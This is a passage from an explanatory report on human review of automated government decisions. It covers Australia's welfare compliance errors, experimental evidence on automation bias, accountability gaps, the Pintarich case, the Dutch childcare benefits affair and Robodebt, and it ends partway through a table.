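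External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused them in September, but concluded that it had enough information to act once it received the draft advice. While DEWR waited, job seekers bore the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. The July pause covered only one power. Another 45 people wrongly received automatic cancellations under a different provision, which DEWR paused in September 2024.

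Two software faults kept people in the penalty zone for too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. The fixes for these faults created a third, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people. An agency therefore needs to test an urgent repair as carefully as any other new version.

The 985 unlawful decisions affected 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. DEWR began contacting people in June 2025, more than three years after the law changed. By 1 December, 604 people had received A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each.

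DEWR reviewed every cancellation, but chose to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had exercised the discretion properly. Reviewers therefore had to make a judgement that nobody had made at the time, often from records that might not describe the person's relevant circumstances. People who disagreed had to supply evidence about events, some more than three years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because the agencies had made the error and then delayed dealing with it.

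The government now plans to add the missing human decision. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promises that people will consider each job seeker's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and experience of family violence, before reducing or cancelling a payment for failing to meet these obligations. It also says the department will remove automation where the law requires it to do so.

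The department's secretary decides when each power can restart, and must first be satisfied that both the decision-making processes and the IT systems will follow the law, according to DEWR's August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. DEWR's *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework* reports that two other paused powers resumed on 26 October 2026. One allows cancellation when a person does not meet a requirement to reconnect with the service within four weeks, and the other allows suspension for refusing work. The department expects the remaining powers, including cancellation for persistent failures, to return in early 2027.

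The department told Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, that it was making the necessary IT changes and improving training. Members of its own advisory group argued in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), that the department had not adequately shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They also noted that the rules behind the returning cancellations had ended more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause. These organisations campaign against the penalties, but their request for evidence is reasonable, especially as the official who approves the restart heads the department that missed the original change.

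## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but the evidence gives agencies little reason to expect them to catch most. Reviewers have done best when they could see for themselves the facts that the software got wrong.

Researchers have measured how often people follow a system, how often they correct its errors, and whether people and software together decide better than either would alone. A reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the benefits agency's system flags 12,000 claims, of which 1,200 are valid, and two teams of officials each overturn 1,200 flags. Both teams therefore agree with the system 90 per cent of the time. The first team overturns all 1,200 mistaken flags. The second picks flags at random, so it approves about 120 valid claims, wrongly refuses about 1,080 others and pays about 1,080 claimants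 who do not qualify.

### How often people go along with the system

Clerks in Polish job centres almost never changed the software's decisions. From 2014, the software sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview, and the profile determined what help the job centre could offer. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Clerks could therefore have corrected errors in fewer than one case in a hundred, however many profiles were wrong. If one profile in ten was wrong, they missed at least nine-tenths of the errors.

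American judges have been much harder to influence. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) gives early results from a trial in a working court that randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Receiving it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. If a judge mostly ignores such a tool, its errors do little damage, but the court also gains little from having it.

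Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias by asking participants to assess teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm, and a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants had the same result. Officials who defer to a computer might therefore defer just as readily to a confident colleague.

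The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Machine-learned models then predicted their performance. In the main experiment, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking were shown these 528 people as applicants, in pairs, and each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

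About a third of the professionals chose without software. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the software rated one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. They also followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, so the warning did not make them noticeably more careful.

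### When the output is wrong

The strongest field evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county started showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from administrative records. If the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

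The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 calls. Running this as an experiment would be unethical because it would mean deliberately giving workers false information about children at risk.

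The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the mix of calls changed. They investigated 71 per cent of the calls that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, up from 58 per cent before. They also departed from the tool quite often, investigating 66 per cent of all the calls that their screens labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those that had the label only because of the fault.

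Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. The home visits largely confirmed their judgement. Of the calls they investigated in this range, more than half of the underrated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

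This is good evidence, because trained staff were making real decisions with serious consequences. But the workers investigated most of the families whom the software had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that workers noticed when a score was too high. This matters for a benefits agency that flags claims for refusal, because inflated scores are the errors that would harm claimants.

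The fault was also fairly easy to notice. For example, the software might have counted no earlier contact with a family when the worker's records listed several. An error in how a model weights correct records is harder to notice, because no single entry looks wrong.

In Maryland, people had similarly miscalculated some of the sentences recommended to judges. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high by mistake, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, mainly resisted scores that were too low. Perhaps people notice errors most readily when the output conflicts with what they were already inclined to do.

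Newer experiments test advice from language models. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) studied 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. These caseworkers do not decide claims, and they know less about SNAP than government eligibility officials because they cover many programmes. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions on topics where state auditors often find errors.

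In the experiment, 31 caseworkers worked without help and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent. The table shows how often caseworkers correctly answered the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion at least once.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
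|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where caseworkers least needed help. On these figures, a chatbot would have to be right just over 80 per cent of the time to improve caseworkers' answers to easy questions, but only about one time in six to improve their answers to hard ones. The estimate for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them, but it suggests that chatbot advice can make officials worse at simple claims.

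Reviewers can also pass on a system's bias even when they often reject its advice. In the European experiment, professionals without software tended to favour women and Germans. Those who used the generic model disfavoured women instead, and the model pushed their choices against Italians. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. Participants went against the software almost half the time, but its small, consistent influence was still enough to change the overall result. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

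In Michigan, the share of fraud findings that were wrong fell from 93 per cent without human review to 44 per cent with it, so review at first seems to have made a large difference. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's system falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

Suppose Michigan's reviewers had received the same mix of cases that the software handled alone. Of every 1,000 accusations, 930 would have been false and 70 true. To reach an error rate of 44 per cent while keeping all the true accusations, reviewers would have had to drop about 875 of the 930 false ones, or 94 per cent. Reviewers in Allegheny County and Los Angeles did far worse than that. Much of the gap is therefore more likely to come from differences between the two groups of cases.

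### Whether people and software decide better together

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if they correct more than they introduce. If software is right in a share *a* of cases, the reviewer must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. That threshold is nine times for software that is right 90 per cent of the time and about 32 times for software that is right 97 per cent of the time.

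At the benefits agency, 10,800 of the 12,000 flags are right and 1,200 are wrong. Officials who overturn 60 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the right ones correct 720 errors and introduce 540, a small improvement. If they overturn 10 per cent of the right flags, they introduce 1,080 errors, and the agency would make fewer mistakes without them. But this comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment, the officials still reduce the total harm.

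Experiments mostly find that people do better with software than without it, but no better than the person or the software alone, whichever is stronger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people chose among fixed options, as an official does when deciding a claim, the shortfall was 0.27.

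The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and the software with 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. With the same design, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the software with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

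More than 95 per cent of the systems in that analysis left the final decision to a person, as human-in-the-loop rules require. Green uses this kind of evidence to argue that governments should not rely on human oversight to make an algorithm acceptable.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, and by October they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and results varied greatly between experiments. Still, the conclusion matches that of the first analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

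As software improves, it will more often beat agency officials on measured accuracy. Adding a reviewer will then tend to lower accuracy, unless the reviewer knows something the software does not. These experiments measure only outcomes such as correct answers or speed, and don't account for the value of giving a claimant a hearing or whether the law lets software decide at all.

The Los Angeles caseworkers averaged 49 per cent accuracy without the chatbot's suggestions and 70 per cent with them. Even when the chatbot was right at least 96 per cent of the time, they averaged only 76 per cent, because they rejected many correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". As a group, the caseworkers also trusted wrong suggestions too much. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

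A randomised trial with government officials found no benefit from using a language-model tool over working unaided. Magesh and colleagues worked on the tool with Colorado's labour department, for the officials who decide unemployment claims. These officials often have to find out why someone left a job, for example when the claimant and the employer give different accounts. The tool suggested topics to pursue and drafted questions, which the official could edit or delete. The trial used real past cases, and a quality assurance team rated the results.

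Officials liked using the tool, and their fact-finding with it was much better than the department's historical record. But it was no better or faster than that of officials in the same trial who worked without AI, though it may have been more consistent. The officials without AI must also have beaten the historical record, perhaps because people work more carefully in a trial. A department that only compared its figures before and after introducing the tool would have credited the tool with this improvement. The trial tested how well officials gathered facts, so it does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim.

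*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) similarly reports that in the American bail trial, the assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure in bail cases because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Random assignment helps because the cases with and without the assessment should be alike on average. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made decisions less accurate. The language model result is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far more capable.

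In other American courts, judges seem to have done harm by overriding the software. A study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges would have imprisoned considerably fewer people, without reducing public safety, if they had followed the algorithm (cited in Walter 2023, a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW). This does not necessarily contradict the bail trial, because the courts and the measures of success were different, but it does mean that a high rate of overrides is not proof of good oversight.

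### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or act on a flag that other evidence contradicts. At the benefits agency, an official might approve a doubtful claim because its risk score is low, or refuse a valid one because its score is high.

Reviewers can defer to a system out of habit, largely regardless of how good its advice is. The Los Angeles caseworkers said they followed the chatbot about 70 per cent of the time, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers who had agreed more in the past were more likely to agree again. Reviewers may also overrate a system. According to Walter, British police assumed that a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly three times as often as it actually did.

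Reviewers may also leave mistakes uncorrected because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An official who can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it has the same disincentive on every claim.

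People rely on software more when a task is complex or they have to hurry, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. In Los Angeles, caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one. They could have spent longer checking the chatbot's suggestions, but there is little sign that they did. About 37 per cent of participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. The researchers kept them in the main results because they thought including distracted caseworkers better reflected real working conditions.

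The reviewer may also have nothing to check the output against. Allegheny's workers had the call and the county's records. The Los Angeles caseworkers agreed not to look anything up, so they had only their own knowledge. In a real office, caseworkers with time to check could consult the policy manual, so the experiment may overstate the harm a wrong suggestion would do there.

It is harder to measure whether reviewers lose skill from lack of practice. Allegheny's workers had learned to read case records before they saw a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Their data end 17 months after its introduction, which is too soon to tell. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the experiments in their 2026 analysis do not show how working with AI affects skills over time. Officials who rarely decide a claim from scratch may plausibly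 get worse at it, but there is much less evidence on this than on deference.

Reviewers often get no feedback. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they could not judge the AI's performance or their own because they never learned how their decisions turned out. Benefits officials have much the same problem, because they cannot tell a wrongly refused claimant who does not appeal from one who was rightly refused.

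Reviewers can also treat groups differently by following the software's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. In one of the Dutch experiments, participants were more likely to act on a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear in the later experiment with civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

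In Kentucky, the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began receiving risk scores, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk rating if the defendant was Black. Preliminary results from the bail trial also suggested that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. But in Allegheny County, the researchers found no significant change in racial disparities.

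An agency could therefore test its software, find no bias, and still discriminate because its officials dismiss flags more readily for some claimants than for others. In the European experiment, participants' preferences influenced their choices as much with the software as without it.

### Why the results differ, and what carries over to agencies

The table compares the conditions in which reviewers worked in four of these settings.

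| Reviewers | Evidence apart from the output | Cost of disagreeing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline workers | The call and the county's records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | They often noticed scores that were too low, but less often ones that were too high |
| Los Angeles caseworkers | Their own knowledge | None | Wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by about half |
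| European professionals | The same facts about applicants that the software had | Usually lower pay, because the software predicted well | They often rejected advice but still passed on its bias |
| Polish job-centre clerks | An interview with the jobseeker | Possible trouble with supervisors | They changed fewer than 1 per cent of profiles |

Having evidence independent of the system seems to have mattered more than being formally free to disagree with it. The Los Angeles caseworkers could reject any suggestion without penalty, while Allegheny's workers had to involve a supervisor, yet Allegheny's workers were better at resisting errors. But the Polish clerks had met the people they were profiling and still changed almost nothing, so evidence is not enough if officials lack the time or confidence to use it. The settings also differed in many other ways, and no experiment has varied these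 conditions one at a time in a working agency.

The type of task probably matters too, though researchers disagree about how. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as a fault in an aircraft, whereas studies in which people reject good advice more often concern predictions. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that, of the studies it collected, most that showed automation bias involved predictions. It suggests that people rely on the software because predicting is difficult. A benefits agency has both kinds of task. An official can check whether the wages on a claim belong to the claimant, but can only predict whether a job seeker will find work within three months.

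The same survey gives a reason not to apply laboratory results directly to officials. Nine of its studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave professionals tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. This supports the more favourable findings from Allegheny County. But the Los Angeles participants were also professionals, with about four years' experience on average, and wrong suggestions still misled them badly. Professional experience probably helps most when reviewers know the particular rules involved.

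The stakes in experiments are also small. In the European study, human resources professionals earned an average of €6.00 and bankers €4.40. A real official who wrongly refuses a claim may leave someone without rent money, which should encourage care. But the official may also have to explain to a manager why they overrode the software, and few experiments recreate that pressure.

A tool's results in real use can differ from its trial results because people stop using it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40 per cent on average in a randomised trial. But chatbot use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, a suggestion appeared automatically beside every question, whereas in a working office the caseworker has to decide to ask and then phrase the question well.

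For some decisions, nobody can say for certain whether the reviewer was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses hiring as an example. The supplier of a system may define fairness by a statistical measure, while the person overseeing it has to apply discrimination law, which depends more on context and judges' intuition. If the two disagree about a candidate, it is hard to establish whether the software has unduly influenced the person. The benefits agency can check afterwards whether its officials noticed that a claim included somebody else's wages. But if the law lets it accept a late claim for good reason, two careful officials might decide the same case differently, and the agency would have no single correct answer to compare their decisions with.

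## Who answers for a wrong decision when a person and a system both took part?

Suppose the benefits agency refuses a claim because somebody else's wages are on the claimant's record. The software matched the wrong file, an official missed the mistake, and a manager had allowed only 72 seconds for each review. The claimant wants an explanation and her money. She may also want whoever was at fault to face consequences.

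Accountability for a decision includes the duties to explain it, to correct it if it is wrong, and to bear the consequences. An accountability gap arises when a decision causes harm and no one has one of these duties, or when the duty falls on someone who cannot fairly carry it.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses Mark Bovens's model of accountability, in which an actor gives an account to a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a parliament, the actor's professional peers or the public. An official can tell a tribunal what was in the claimant's file, but an auditor may have to ask the supplier how the software matches records.

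### From the reviewing official to the minister

| Who | Can explain | Can correct | May face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing official | What they read and why they agreed | This claim, if they may reopen it | Discipline for carelessness |
| Manager | Why reviews take 72 seconds | Staffing, instructions and the score that triggers a flag | A poor appraisal or discipline |
| Agency head | Why the agency adopted the system and on what legal basis | The whole system and past refusals | An inquiry, sometimes after leaving office |
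| Supplier | How the software matches and scores claims | The fault in the software | Whatever the contract provides |
| Minister | Why the government wanted the policy | The policy, its funding and, through parliament, the law | Questions in parliament or loss of office |

The more senior people in an agency are, the more power they have to correct mistakes and the less they know about individual claims. The agency head could stop the system but has never seen this claimant's payslips, while the official who has her file cannot repair the matching software.

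The people involved cannot pass their legal duties to the software. Writing as ombudsman for the Australian state of New South Wales, Miller argues in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* that only a legal person can hold a statutory power. He expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common cause of unlawful automated decisions. Such mistakes are hard to attribute to one person because a lawyer may interpret the statute, a policy officer write the rule and a programmer code it.

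Even someone whose job is to correct decisions may lack the power to do so. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes Australian assessment programmes in which a reviewer can only order a new assessment, and the system then decides again. An applicant may win the review and receive the same decision if the system still has the wrong data.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

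*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and was partly to blame. But criminal and civil liability fell on the operator despite the flaws in the software and the company's poor safety culture.

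A benefits official with 72 seconds per claim is similarly exposed to blame. If the agency investigates each missed error separately, it will find an official who did not check the wage record, and it may never ask why none of its officials had time to check.

Reviewers should not be excused altogether. An official who had 10 minutes and ignored a letter in which the claimant wrote that she had never worked for that employer deserves some of the blame. Chiodo and colleagues also make an exception for people who act maliciously or with serious negligence. The official's share of the blame should depend on whether they could have discovered the error and changed the result.

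### Choices made before any claim arrives

The most important choice may be where managers set the score that triggers a flag, which no reviewer sees them make. When the benefits agency's managers lowered that score, they exposed another 8,000 people a year, most of whom qualified, to possible refusal. Claimants receive letters about their own claims, but nobody tells them about the threshold or offers them an appeal against it.

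Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls reliance on late review the "oversight fallacy". By the time a reviewer sees a result, designers have already chosen the system's goals, its data and how it trades one goal against another, so a harmful result may come from a system that is working as they intended. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political failures, where nobody with a mandate has decided how much fairness to give up for efficiency. The threshold raises both administrative and political questions, but the agency may treat it as a technical setting.

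Courts seldom review an agency's use of software to choose whom to investigate, at least at that stage. Daly explains in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that judicial review generally requires a decision that affects someone's rights, interests or privileges. A challenger might succeed with evidence that the agency was targeting a particular group, but outsiders rarely have that evidence.

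Santoro's argument goes a little too far if it implies that nobody can review design choices. In *Bridges*, the court reviewed whether the police had checked their facial recognition software for bias, because equality law placed that duty on the force itself. Few other design choices are subject to a comparable duty.

### Missing information and lost rights

The agency may owe the claimant an explanation that only the system's supplier can give. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property law protected it.

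Secrecy is only one cause of such problems. Some information makes sense only to people with technical training, and some models work in ways that do not match human reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity", when staff do not think to record something that later turns out to matter. For example, the benefits agency may have kept every score but not thought to record what its officials saw on screen. Nobody could then establish whether the official could have noticed the wrong wages.

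The claimant can also lose rights when an official is involved, because a meaningful review takes her case outside the rules on solely automated decisions. She can still appeal and ask for reasons under ordinary administrative law, but the official may give reasons based on her file and never mention the score that led to the review. Once its high-risk rules apply, the EU's AI Act will partly close this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role even when an official made the decision.

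### A letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed A$1,156,787.72 in November 2014, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official discussed the debt with Pintarich, then keyed information into a computer template that generated a letter. The official did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this amount as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

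In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not decide again. Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia rejected this. They agreed that his reading of the letter was the natural one, and that reading would have saved him nearly A$318,000. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

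The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make people less able to rely on government letters. They thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

Justice Kerr dissented, saying the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" because departments already make decisions in bulk without human thought. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to a difference between what its official thought and what the template produced. He also found it artificial that the tax office treated the payment arrangement in the letter as a decision but not the statement about interest. The bank, too, had relied on the letter when it lent the money.

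The High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls the refusal a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision.

People may still be able to challenge a refusal made by software after *Pintarich*. The majority said its general test might not suit every issue, and it distinguished cases about whether a tribunal may hear an appeal. Daly adds that a statute authorising automated decisions would undercut the argument that a machine's output is not a decision. The risk that a person cannot challenge a refusal is greater when an agency automates its letters without such a statute. Kerr's approach seems fairer in that situation, because it makes the agency bear the consequences of a bad template it chose to use.

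### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive a benefit from the tax administration, which pays in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the administration used a self-learning model to help select applications for checks. Amnesty International described the process in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. The model gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then had to review the high-risk applications by hand, without any information about why the model had scored them that way.

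The officials therefore could not check the suspicion against the facts. Had they known that nationality raised a family's score, they might have objected or at least discounted it. Without knowing the reason for a score, an official could only search the file for something wrong, and a family with complicated childcare arrangements could easily have a document missing.

The administration took an all-or-nothing approach to repayment, so a small mistake could ruin a family. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to prove a few hundred euros of their own childcare costs might have to repay the full €10,000. Parents whom officials labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan.

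Decisions made by people also caused some of the harm. The administration investigated whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud. People had also chosen the harsh repayment policy, which the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld until October 2019. Giving officials better explanations would have made discrimination easier to detect, but a parent correctly found to have made a small mistake would still have faced an enormous debt.

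Parents themselves struggled to get an explanation, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, but an election was only two months away and Rutte remained prime minister after it.

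The legal consequences were also limited. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, a fine that one part of the state paid to another. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the administration. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. Ministers resigned over the scandal, which had harmed tens of thousands of parents, but the question of who had approved nationality as a risk factor received much less public attention.

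### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. Australia's human services department compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with annual income records from the tax office. When the two did not match, the scheme often spread the annual income evenly across the year.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the system calculates that she was overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law.

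Officers used to check about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Information Age reports that the automated scheme aimed to handle that many every week. The department achieved this by dropping much of the work of compliance officers, who had investigated each case and checked discrepancies. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that the online phase of the scheme had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

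Recipients had to do the checking instead, by proving that they had not misreported their income. The scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, and many people no longer had their payslips. The letters also gave no basis for the debt, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), so people could hardly tell what to dispute. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm".

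An official could have noticed that the student had no job in the second half of the year. But adding an official would not have made the method lawful, because a debt that rests only on averaged income is just as wrong when a person calculates it. Robodebt itself began with a manual programme.

Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, made 57 recommendations in the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). She asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. She also said that people should have a clear way to seek review, that departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. None of the recommendations would require an official to approve every debt.

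Other recommendations concerned the people who had designed and defended the scheme. Holmes recommended that policy proposals include any legal advice on whether they needed new legislation, and that officials finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. She also recommended that the public service commissioner be able to investigate former agency heads, who could otherwise escape discipline by leaving before anyone established the facts.

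The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle. It said that ministers in the previous government "bear ultimate responsibility" but that there were also serious failings in the public service. In 2024, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) separately examined six people Holmes had referred to it and heard from more than 40 witnesses. Its report came more than ten years after the scheme began.

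Robodebt also shows how hard it is to judge in advance which systems need close supervision. Daly points out that the scheme might not have counted as high-impact under Canada's directive, because the agency could reverse the debts. But cancelling a debt doesn't undo the years someone spent afraid of debt collectors.

### Does closer involvement make responsibility harder to trace?

Chiodo and colleagues want people to take a larger part in decisions than they did in either scandal, but argue that this has a drawback. They model human involvement using an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. It is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In their model, the official is the outside source.

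The table applies their three main set-ups to the benefits agency. Here *x* is the claim, *m* is the software's calculation and *h* is the official's response.

| Set-up | How the result comes about | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | *m*(*x*), unless the official stops the process | Releases the refusal or blocks it |
| Endpoint action | *h*(*m*(*x*)) | Sees the software's analysis and chooses the outcome |
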